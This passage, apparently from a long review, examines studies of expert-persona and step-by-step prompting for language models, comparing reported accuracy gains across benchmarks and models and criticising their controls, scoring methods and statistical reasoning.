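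The study tested more than one model family. Llama 2 70B gained 5.0 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MultiArith, 0.1 on SVAMP and 7.0 on Last Letters. The accuracy of Vicuna-33B, an open model trained on user-shared conversations, changed by −0.6 to +3.0 points on five datasets. The 60-point gain on Last Letters occurred only with ChatGPT, whose replies the team had used to build the prompts.

### Later tests of the same idea

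Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, used many of the same question sets with a later version of the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Their one-line persona was "You are a" followed by a job that the model had suggested for the question. It raised accuracy on AQUA-RAT by 1.8 points, from 62.6% to 64.4%, compared with 10.3 points in the earlier study. The gain was smaller mainly because the baseline was higher than the earlier study's 53.5%. On Last Letters the gain was 27 points, down from 60. This was not a strict replication, because both the role prompt and the model version had changed.

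Kim and colleagues also ran the control that Kong and colleagues had left out, a plain description of the task with no role. On AQUA-RAT, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 65.75% with the persona and 65.35% with an instruction to solve the math question and come up with a correct answer, a difference of one question out of 254.

If a role acts as a hidden trigger, combining it with an explicit trigger phrase should add little to using either alone. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models up to GPT-4.1, and on six of them they ran a role both with and without a request to think step by step. Given the role, the six averaged 64.0% on AQUA-RAT with the request and 64.4% without it, so the request added nothing. Averages were 60.2% for the trigger phrase alone and 61.5% for the question alone.

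The advantage of the role prompts is less certain. Khan and colleagues reported the best-scoring combination of role and position for each model, the best of 24 for some models, and ran no significance tests. Their largest gain was 44 points, for Gemma 3 12B on AQUA-RAT, but that model scored 23% with the trigger phrase, close to blind guessing among five options. On a science quiz, the same model lost 34 points relative to the bare question. Swings this large suggest that the prompts changed how often the scoring program could find the answer. The study used one message instead of a conversation, so it did not repeat Kong and colleagues' full procedure, and it did not include reasoning models.

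### Experts against the wrong experts

Written reasoning cannot explain the exam results of Salewski and colleagues, because they had the models answer without reasoning in writing first. They gave the model an MMLU question and asked which option it would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. For Vicuna-13B, they counted as the answer whichever option letter was most probable as the first token of the reply. For ChatGPT, they ended the prompt with "The answer is option" so that the reply would start with a letter.

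The models answered each question as an expert in its subject, as experts in other subjects from the same field, and as experts from other fields. The team used six wordings of the instruction to reduce the influence of any one phrase. On average, the expert in the exact subject scored highest, followed by experts from the same field and then those from other fields. This order held for both models, except on subjects where Vicuna scored close to chance, such as high school macroeconomics.

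This ranking shows that a matching role beats a mismatched one, but not that it beats no role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues list the study among those without a no-persona control. The closest substitute is the average over four neutral personas (a student, an average student, a person and an average person). On ChatGPT, these did as well as experts from the right field, which suggests that some of the gap exists because mismatched roles lower the score.

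In a different experiment, Salewski and colleagues found clear evidence that an assigned role can lower accuracy. ChatGPT described car models in character, and an image-matching program tried to identify photographs from the descriptions. The program's accuracy was 54.9% when ChatGPT played a 20-year-old and about 4% when it played a two-year-old. ChatGPT presumably knew the same facts about cars in both cases but left most of them out when playing the two-year-old.

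An expert persona also tells the model what subject the question is from. To check whether this explains the persona's effect, the team switched to MMLU's official prompt, which names the subject for every persona. Scores rose, perhaps because of that extra clue, but the ranking of the experts stayed the same, so the subject's name does not fully explain the effect.

Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, nearly repeated the exam test but added the control it lacked, comparing an expert role with the bare question. They also used MMLU and took the most probable option as the answer.

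| Model | No role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 58.9% |

The largest gain is 1.5 points. Zhuang and colleagues take the rise across the Qwen3 models as a sign that stronger models benefit more. That is possible, but the evidence comes mainly from one model. The researchers also translated the role into seven other languages. The Chinese version lowered the accuracy of all four Qwen3 models, by up to 3.2 points, although their Chinese developer trained them on a lot of Chinese text.

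### Better answers or longer ones

Xu and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 three examples of an instruction paired with a description of a suitable expert. For each of 52,000 new instructions, GPT-3.5 then wrote its own expert description and answered the instruction with that description in the prompt. Most of the instructions were open-ended requests without a single right answer, and the study measured something other than accuracy.

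GPT-4 compared 500 of the new answers with ordinary GPT-3.5 answers, preferring the expert version in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 23%. The expert answers were also 28% longer, averaging 138 words against 108. Xu and colleagues took the length as a sign of thoroughness, but a judge that favors longer answers would have produced the same result. This concern is common enough that Kim and colleagues explicitly instructed their judging model to ignore length.

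The descriptions also contained information about the subject. When asked about the structure of an atom, GPT-3.5 first wrote a long description of a physicist who knows about protons, neutrons, electrons in shells around a nucleus, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. Its answer in that role covered those points, including two forces that the ordinary answer had left out. In effect, GPT-3.5 had written an outline and then filled it in. A fixed line telling the model to imagine being an expert contained no such outline, and it left the average answer length unchanged at 109 words.

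The team trained a small open chatbot on the expert answers. By GPT-4's scoring, the chatbot reached about 96% of ChatGPT's quality on 80 questions, but the team said this figure needed more rigorous validation.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested the method on questions with right answers. They checked 750 reasoning questions by hand for errors and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Llama 3 models. Expert personas raised accuracy by an average of 1 point, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). This is consistent with the original finding, because an answer can be fuller and more pleasant to read without being correct more often. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) similarly reports higher judged quality in five of eight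 categories of open-ended task but lower accuracy on MMLU.

### Questions a persona fixes and questions it breaks

Large gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Kim and colleagues compared the answers to each question with and without a persona. The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions. Kim and colleagues do not name the model that gave these answers.

| Question set | Questions | Wrong without persona, right with it | Right without persona, wrong with it | Net change |
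|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 254 | 40 | 35 | +2.0 points |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 282 | 236 | +2.0 points |
| Shuffled Objects | 750 | 136 | 97 | +5.2 points |
| Coin Flip | 500 | 20 | 90 | −14.0 points |

On AQUA-RAT, 75 of the 254 questions were answered correctly under one prompt and wrongly under the other, and they split between the two prompts about as evenly as chance would predict. On Coin Flip, the persona clearly lowered accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the model chose the persona of a civil engineer for a math problem set on a construction site, then got the math wrong. In another, the model lost track of who held which present when it answered as a "Gift Exchange Analyst", although it had tracked them correctly without the persona.

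Not all of these changes come from the persona, because a model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt. A second run without the persona would have measured this variation, but the comparison doesn't include one. The variation between runs may be considerable. For GPT-3.5-turbo on Coin Flip with the team's own method, the paper reports 59.6% in one table and 64.0%, averaged over three runs, in another.

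### Combining the two answers

If a persona corrects some of a model's answers and makes others wrong, always picking the better of the answers with and without the persona would beat using either prompt alone. Kim and colleagues built a method called Jekyll & Hyde that tries to do this. The model generates a job title suited to the question, then answers once in that role and once without it. The same model then chooses between the answers. It compares them in both orders, because models tend to favor an answer for its position, and tries again if the two choices disagree. After five failed attempts, the method gives no answer.

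The table averages their results over the same 12 question sets that Kong and colleagues used.

| Model | No persona | Persona | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2% | 84.7% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68.6% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% | 78.4% | 80.3% |

The 10-point gain on GPT-4 that Kim and colleagues emphasize is measured against using no persona. The gain over the persona alone is 1.5 points. Most of the persona's gain on GPT-4 comes from Last Letters, where accuracy rose from 19.8% to 92.8%. On the other sets, the persona added 2.6 points on average. Llama 3 8B already scored 86.4% on Last Letters without a persona, and the persona lowered its accuracy on 7 of the 12 sets. The hidden-trigger idea would predict this for a model that already writes out its steps.

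The judge may add accuracy for a reason unrelated to personas. It is instructed to solve the question itself before comparing the two answers, so the combined method makes at least three attempts at every question. A fair comparison is a majority vote over a similar number of answers. On AQUA-RAT, the combined method beat a vote without personas by 6.0 points on GPT-4 and 1.8 on GPT-3.5-turbo. On Llama 3 8B, the newest of the three models, the vote was more accurate by 6.6 points, 60.6% to 54.1%. The vote was also slightly more accurate on Shuffled Objects, 49.9% to 48.6%.

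## Large controlled tests of expert personas

Early studies tried a few roles on a few models, so one role that happened to do well or one unusual model could sway the result. Later studies tested far more roles and tasks, and compared answers to the same questions with and without each role.

### 162 roles against none

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, balanced across 26 subjects. Of these roles, 112 were occupations, such as lawyer, dentist and blacksmith, and 50 were relationships, such as mother, classmate and boss.

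Each role appeared in four wordings: "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer", and both again with "Imagine" in front. In the study's 2024 revision, the role usually went in the system message and the question in the user message, with an instruction to reply with only the option number. The control was the same user message with no system message. With 162 roles and four wordings, each model had to produce about 1.56 million answers.

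A role can raise accuracy by getting a model to reason in writing, as the math-teacher conversation did for ChatGPT. Here the models were told to give only a number, so they could not do this, and a role could help only by changing their immediate answer.

The team tested nine open models: Flan-T5-XXL from Google, Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, and Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Across models, no role gave significantly higher accuracy than the control. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama 3 70B than for the smaller models, while none of the 162 roles significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

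A role that matched the subject scored only about 0.4 percentage points higher than one that didn't, or roughly 10 questions out of 2,410. "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer". Roles from work and school worked slightly better than roles from family life.

The control may have included a role for Qwen2.5. Its default system prompt calls the model a helpful assistant, and the software normally inserts that prompt if the developer supplies no system message. If that happened here, the Qwen results compare 162 roles with the role of helpful assistant.

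### Two versions with opposite conclusions

The 2023 version of the same study concluded that social roles "consistently" improve performance. It used 2,457 questions and three older models: Flan-T5, Llama 2 7B and an OPT model from Meta. The gain over the control from the role that did best on training questions was highly significant on Llama 2 (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²) and marginally significant on Flan-T5 (p = 0.03).

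In the revision, Zheng and colleagues replaced Llama 2 and OPT with newer models and also changed the prompts, so it is impossible to tell which change removed the gain. The 2023 role prompt for Llama 2 and OPT included an instruction to expect "a role-playing context" before the question. The control prompt left that out, so the two prompts differed in more than the role. In the revised prompts for chat models, the user message is identical in both conditions.

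The two versions are closer on which kinds of role do best. Interpersonal roles did best in the 2023 version, and the roles that did best in the 2024 version, those from work and school such as mentor or professor, are also interpersonal.

### The best role for each question

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose well above the control when they looked at the results and picked, for each question, a role that had answered it correctly. This suggests that the right role exists for most questions and that the user only has to find it.

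But the same gain appears even when roles don't help. Suppose a model knows the answers to 4 of 10 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 6, and changing the role only reshuffles the guesses. Every role then scores 4 + 6 × 0.25 = 5.5 out of 10 on average, the same as no role.

Now suppose the model answers in five roles, and a question counts as correct if any of the five gets it right. The chance that all five miss a guessed question is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so at least one gets it right 76% of the time. The expected score rises to 4 + 6 × 0.76 = 8.6 out of 10. With 162 roles it would be almost 10. A user can't get this gain because they don't know which guess is right.

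A real model's answers under different roles agree much more often than independent guesses do, so the inflation is smaller than in this example. Two tests could show whether roles add anything beyond this inflation. One is to pick the best role for each question in one run and see whether it stays ahead in another run. The other is to replace the 162 roles with 162 meaningless edits to the prompt and see whether the best edit does just as well.

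If some roles suited certain questions, a program should be able to learn which ones. In 2023 the team tried choosing the role whose wording was most similar to the question, training a classifier to recognize the question's subject, training another to predict the best role directly, and asking Llama 2 to choose. The subject classifier was right 78% of the time. The role classifier found the right role for 33% of questions on Flan-T5, compared with about 1% by guessing, but the roles it chose still gave poor accuracy. The paper's revised version concludes that such predictions often do no better than picking a role at random.

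Newer models are not reliable at choosing their own roles either. Khan and colleagues combined roles with a step-by-step request. They asked each model 100 times which role would suit a benchmark and used its most frequent answer. The table shows the AQUA-RAT scores of the four OpenAI models whose choice differed from the best of eight fixed roles.

| Model | No role | Best role from the list | Model's own choice |
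|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3% | 82.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1% | 86.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0% | 78.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 78.7% | 73.6% |

Three of the four did worse with the role they chose than with no role. The column for the list looks better partly because it shows the best of several attempts on the same 254 questions.

### Three things a persona should do

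Luz de Araujo and colleagues first defined three requirements for what a persona should do, with a measure for each, whereas most persona studies test which personas raise a score. Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) its accuracy without one.

- Expertise advantage: an expert in the subject should do at least as well as no persona. The measure is Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T), which should be zero or more.
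- Robustness: a detail that has nothing to do with the task, such as a name, should change nothing. The measure is the lowest Adv(p, T) over a group of irrelevant personas, which should be zero.
- Fidelity: a relevant attribute should change accuracy in the expected direction, so that a graduate does better than someone with only primary schooling. The measure is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the expected order of the personas and the observed one.

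Kendall's τ measures how closely the observed order of the personas matches the expected order by comparing them in pairs. Suppose the expected order, from worst to best, is a math expert, an algebra expert and a group theory expert, and they score 60%, 64% and 62%. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

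The team tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total. The tasks included GSM8K, competition mathematics, logic puzzles and the 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro. Some expert personas stayed the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". Others were tailored to each question by Gemma 2 27B, which named three increasingly specific experts, for example in history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

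Expert personas met the first requirement in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. These rates don't show that personas help, because a persona with no effect would also pass in about 97% of tasks at the usual significance threshold and fail the rest by chance.

Actual improvement was less common. In the best case, Llama 3.1 70B with moderately specialized experts, accuracy rose significantly in 10 of 27 tasks (37%) and fell significantly in none. With the most specialized experts, Gemma 2 27B lost accuracy in 22% of the tasks and gained in half as many.

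### Fixed and tailored experts

In a regression pooling all the models and tasks, the tailored experts produced significant gains, and the two more specialized levels did best. The fixed experts had a small, nonsignificant positive effect, which agrees with the result for 162 fixed roles on MMLU.

The two studies also agree on the effect of matching the role to the subject. In the regression, moving from an unrelated expert to one in a related field added 0.2 points, and moving from there to one in the exact field added another 0.2. The total of 0.4 points is the same as Zheng and colleagues found with other prompts and mostly other models.

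Tailored experts probably did better at least partly because their descriptions contain information about the question. For a question about two colliding carts, the example persona is an expert in "elastic collisions", which identifies the relevant part of physics for a small model. The model that wrote these descriptions was also larger than six of the nine models that received them. Someone using a 3-billion-parameter model does not usually have a 27-billion-parameter model available to classify the question first.

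The clearest case is the knowledge conflicts task. Each question comes with a passage containing altered facts, and the correct answer is the one in the passage, even though it is false in the real world. The example persona is an expert in applying information from passages about music, "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", so its description includes an instruction for solving the task. Personas helped or did no harm on this task in all nine models.

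History followed the same pattern. In physics and engineering, expert personas left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The engineering result is consistent with that of the reliability-engineer trigger, which did not help the larger Llama models, although the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro cover a much wider field than sensors and machine failures.

### Names, colors and social groups

To test robustness, the team gave the models one of 12 names or six favorite colors, with prompts such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". On some tasks, the worst of these prompts lowered a model's score by almost 30 points. The share of tasks with a significant effect ranged from 14%, for Qwen2.5-3B with colors, to 59%, for Llama 3.1 70B with colors and Llama 3.1 8B with names.

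This measure exaggerates the problem because it takes the worst persona in each group. If each color made only random differences, independent of the others, at least one of six would look significantly worse 14% of the time (1 − 0.975⁶). For 12 names, the figure is 26%. The rate for Qwen2.5-3B is what chance would produce, but 59% is far higher. The drop was also significant in the pooled regression, which uses every name and color instead of the worst one.

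Larger models were no more robust than small ones. The team tried three remedies: an instruction to ignore irrelevant attributes, a second request asking the model to revise its persona-free answer in character, and both together. In models with at least 70 billion parameters, the remedies reduced sensitivity to names and colors while preserving the benefit of expertise, but in smaller models they did more harm than good.

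A persona's social identity can reduce accuracy more than a detail such as a favorite color. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 19 personas to four models and tested them on 24 datasets. They found large and widespread drops in reasoning performance for personas from certain social groups. Sometimes a model in character declined to answer. In other cases it answered but was wrong more often, which a user could discover only by comparing scores across personas. Simple instructions in the prompt did not remove the bias.

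Zheng and colleagues found much weaker effects of gender. Gender-neutral roles such as "parent" led to significantly higher accuracy than gendered ones such as "mother" or "father", but the difference was small, and the share of men in an occupation did not predict accuracy (p = 0.56). One likely reason is the answer format, since a model limited to replying with an option number can't write that someone like its persona couldn't know the answer.

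Weak personas also test whether a role controls what a model can do. In the 27-task study, accuracy rose with the persona's level of education fairly often on the largest Llama and Gemma models, in 51% to 88% of tasks, but mostly not on the smaller ones or on Qwen. Each additional level of schooling added 0.7 points on average. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) reports something similar for reasoning models. When a prompt only assigned a role, the models reasoned coherently but did not limit themselves to what the character could plausibly do. OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, did not do so even after researchers spelled out the limits. If a child persona barely reduces such a model's ability, there is little reason to expect a professor persona to increase it.

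### Lower accuracy, more refusals

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, from a team at the University of Southern California, gives the strongest evidence that personas can lower scores on factual questions. The team wrote each persona at lengths of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest only named the role ("You are a mathematician"), while the longest also listed skills and habits such as double-checking every calculation. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. These figures evidently belong to Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with a baseline that high.

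The next table gives MMLU accuracy for five models. "Matched persona" is the persona the team assigned to each subject area, and "average persona" is the mean accuracy over all 12 personas in the study. The last two models are reasoning-distilled, meaning their developer trained them to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average persona | Matched persona |
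|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not run | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

With 14,042 questions per score, sampling error can't explain drops of this size, but the drops probably don't measure lost knowledge well. The team scored MMLU by letter probabilities, which works only if the model is about to write a letter. A system message that makes the model more likely to open with a sentence could change how the four letters rank without affecting what the model knows.

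The Llama results look like an example of this. On social science questions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% it would get by guessing. On the mixed category "other", it fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. The team had no expert persona for either area, so it used the same description of a "genuinely helpful assistant" for both.

This also affects the Qwen result. In the table of main results, the matched STEM and humanities personas did not change Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, which stayed at 68.3% in STEM and 63.6% in the humanities. The whole loss came from the two areas where the helpful assistant was used in place of an expert, but the paper's text describes losses in all four areas.

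Probability scoring is an even worse fit for the reasoning-distilled models, because it makes them answer before they can reason. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's drop from 52.6% to 34.4% holds for that test, but it doesn't predict how the model would do if a user let it think first.

The same team also tested open-ended tasks, with another model, Qwen3-32B, scoring the answers from 1 to 10. Long personas raised the scores for writing, roleplay, reasoning, science and information extraction, which gained the most (+0.65). They lowered coding by 0.65, humanities by 0.20 and math by 0.10. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With the math persona, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one. Most of the category differences are uncertain, because each category has only ten questions and the paper's margins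 for individual scores are often 0.3 to 0.5.

The reasoning-distilled models improved on reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, and a matching expert persona did no better than a random one. The team concludes that these models benefit from the extra text rather than the expertise.

The most convincing gain was in safety. A persona called "safety monitor" raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused on JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get around safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79 prompts. The short version of the persona gained about half as much. This persona works as an instruction, since it directs the model to assess each request for potential harm. The three safety benchmarks contain harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The gain therefore doesn't show whether the persona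 also made the model refuse harmless questions.

From these results, the team built PRISM, which uses personas selectively. The model answers practice questions with and without an expert persona and judges which answer is better. A small switch inside the model then learns when persona-style behavior helps, and a trained add-on supplies that behavior without a persona in the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and more than 70% of the safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average over all tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5. Deciding whether to use a persona based on the type of task is evidently much easier than choosing the best of 162 roles for a single question.

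### Questions without an answer key

People often use personas for advice and explanation, where no answer key exists. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions for 38 kinds of expert, from cardiologists to software architects. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with a role picked from a library of 38 detailed descriptions. One program picked roles by text similarity alone, and another, called hybrid, had Gemini Flash choose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told which prompt had produced them.

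| Quality | No role | General expert | Hybrid choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical, but roles made the answers longer, deeper and harder to read. The team wrote the role descriptions to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so some of this shift comes from the model following those instructions. Neither kind of role raised the accuracy scores.

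Roles helped most with advisory questions, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs. The hybrid method scored 4.40 on these, compared with 4.38 for the bare question. On conceptual questions, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the hybrid method scored 4.32 and the bare question 4.44. The hybrid method scored higher than the bare question in medicine and psychology, but lower in finance, law, science and technology.

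Having one model judge another's answers is a weak substitute for having people read them. A judge model biased toward professional vocabulary would score the role answers higher for depth whether or not a patient could use them. Xiao and colleagues mention this limitation.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on requests from real chat logs in which a user had given the model a role and then a task. The researchers wrote two versions of each request, with and without the role, and attached the same formatting rules to both, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a reply in JSON. A program checked whether the answers followed these rules, and a language model graded everything else against a checklist it had written from the version without the role.

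The table shows the change due to the persona for five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Correctness in the subject | Following the formatting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

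With a persona, all eight models followed the formatting rules 17 to 30 points less often. This is the study's most reliable result because a program checked compliance. The gains in depth remained after controlling for answer length, but they were large only in some model families. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers gained no depth and became slightly less correct.

Ji and colleagues also warn that personas make models more likely to assert unsupported specifics. In an example about treating heart failure, a model answering as a cardiologist made up a reference. The average effect was small, with changes between −2.5 and +0.9 points, and two of the eight models improved slightly.

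### Why the results differ

Several of these studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, which helps to separate the causes of their results. Zheng and colleagues found that none of 162 roles significantly changed its accuracy on MMLU. In the California study, a five-token persona lowered the same model's MMLU accuracy by 3.6 points. Neither the model nor the length of the persona can explain these different results. The remaining differences between the studies are the choice of questions, the five worked examples in the California prompt, and the California study's scoring, which used letter probabilities instead of the model's written reply. Scoring seems the most likely cause, given what happened to Llama 3.1 8B.

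Another part of the disagreement comes from whether the persona is tailored to the question. A fixed role such as "expert in biology" adds almost no information beyond what is already in the question. A role written for one question can name the relevant topic or even the method, and personas of this kind produced significant gains across the 27 tasks. Isolating the effect of the role would require a comparison with a prompt that gives the same information without a persona, such as "This question is about elastic collisions".

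Where the persona is placed matters for some models. The California team put personas in the system prompt and in the user's message, and found that Llama 3.1, which relies heavily on its system prompt, benefited more and lost less with the persona in the system prompt. Placement made little difference for Qwen2.5 or Mixtral, a larger Mistral model. Khan and colleagues tried putting a role before the question, after it, and split around it, and recommend putting it first. Many studies test only one position, so a role that fails in one might do slightly better in another.

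The largest disagreement between studies comes from how each team measured improvement. Fixed personas usually improved ratings from judges looking for depth, professional tone or caution, but they had no effect or did harm when answers were scored against an answer key. These findings are compatible because a persona can make answers sound more like a specialist's without making them correct more often.

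Adding a role had almost no effect on accuracy in a test that scored every prompt the same way. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks with a single method of extracting answers. If a reply contained no readable answer, the software tried again, up to three attempts in total, so a prompt could not easily lose points on format alone. On eight model configurations without built-in reasoning, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, the plain trigger phrase averaged 52.68% accuracy and the version with "as a reliability engineer" averaged 52.52%.

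The team used that same engineer on all ten benchmarks, including medicine, physics and competition mathematics, though only one was about machine failures. The profession was therefore mostly irrelevant, and it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.16 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In four configurations of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, accuracy with the engineer phrase stayed within 0.51 points of accuracy with the direct prompt.

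## Step-by-step prompts on more tasks and newer models

Adding a profession to "Let's think step by step" hardly changed accuracy, so most of an expert trigger's benefit must come from the plain phrase. When first tested in 2022, that phrase greatly improved accuracy on arithmetic and puzzles but did not improve it on commonsense questions. Researchers later tested step-by-step prompts on many more kinds of question, and on models that often reason without being asked.

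### What 110 papers reported

The widest survey is *To CoT or not to CoT?* by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024). They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, for "chain of thought" or its abbreviation. The team read the 516 matches and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with a direct prompt on the same model and questions. They left out methods that query the model several times or give it tools, because these use much more computation than a direct prompt.

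The 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets, which the team sorted into 14 categories. Three categories gained substantially from step-by-step prompting: symbolic tasks such as tracking a coin or sorting words (14.2 points), mathematics (12.3) and logic (6.9). Across the other categories, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step prompting and 56.1 without.

Some of the exceptions also involved mathematical or logical reasoning. Big-Bench Hard had the largest gain outside the three categories, and many of its tasks need counting or deduction. MMLU's moral scenarios subject also gained. Each of its questions presents two separate stories, and the model has to judge both and combine the verdicts to pick an option.

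Where a paper tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues used the best direct prompt and the best step-by-step prompt. This probably favors step-by-step prompting, since researchers who study it are likely to try more versions of it than of the direct prompt. The 0.7-point gain outside mathematics, symbols and logic therefore probably overstates the benefit.

### The same comparison on 14 models

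The team then ran its own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. None was a reasoning model. The table shows zero-shot accuracy averaged over the 14 models.

| Type of question | Direct | Step by step | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU, school science) | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
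| Soft reasoning (reading, murder mysteries) | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Symbolic (formal logic, Big-Bench Hard) | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |

The mathematical average understates the gain because it includes GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on GPQA with both prompts, which is about what guessing would give. Models as strong as GPT-4o should beat guessing, so the GPQA setup may have been faulty. Without GPQA, the average gain is about 37 points.

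The largest single gain was 67.2 points, for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by an average of 1.3 points. The phrase had also lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on this task in 2022.

Answer extraction distorts some of the smaller differences. On the harder of the two school-science sets, GPT-4o mini rose from 82.6% to 93.3% when it reasoned step by step. But the scoring program could not extract an answer from 10.0% of its direct replies, and it had no such failures with the step-by-step ones, so nearly the whole gain may be due to format. Extraction failures can also make step-by-step prompting look worse. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.4 points on CommonsenseQA with step-by-step prompting, but the program could not extract an answer from 8.6% of those replies.

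To see which gains outside mathematics and symbols were real, the team tested each of the 14 models on each of 13 datasets, with a strict significance threshold to allow for the 182 tests. Step-by-step prompting gave a significant gain in 59 of them, including 26 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Ten models gained significantly on StrategyQA, and six did on MuSR, a set of long puzzles that includes the murder mysteries. The questions in StrategyQA and MuSR were designed to need several steps.

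The wording of the trigger mattered little when Sprague and colleagues compared four well-known versions on Llama 3.1 8B over seven datasets. They tried the plain phrase, a Plan-and-Solve prompt, and the phrases that APE and OPRO had found, and none was consistently better than the others. Few-shot prompts helped on nearly the same datasets as zero-shot ones.

### Questions with an equals sign

MMLU covers subjects from algebra to law, so a gain on the whole set could come from any of them. To find the source, the team trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words in the question and in the model's reasoning, whether reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The symbol "=" alone predicted this as well as the whole classifier did.

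They then divided the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reasoning. For GPT-4o, 10.3% of the questions fell into the equals-sign group. Step-by-step prompting raised its overall MMLU score by 4.2 points, 2.4 of which came from that group. Accuracy therefore rose by about 23 points on questions in that group and by about 2 points on the rest.

According to the paper's introduction, questions with an equals sign account for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, but it ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. Most models also gained 1 to 3 points on questions without an equals sign, so the claim that MMLU gains come only from mathematics is too strong. It fits MMLU-Pro better, where about 40% of the questions had an equals sign and these accounted for 89% of a much larger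 gain for the median model.

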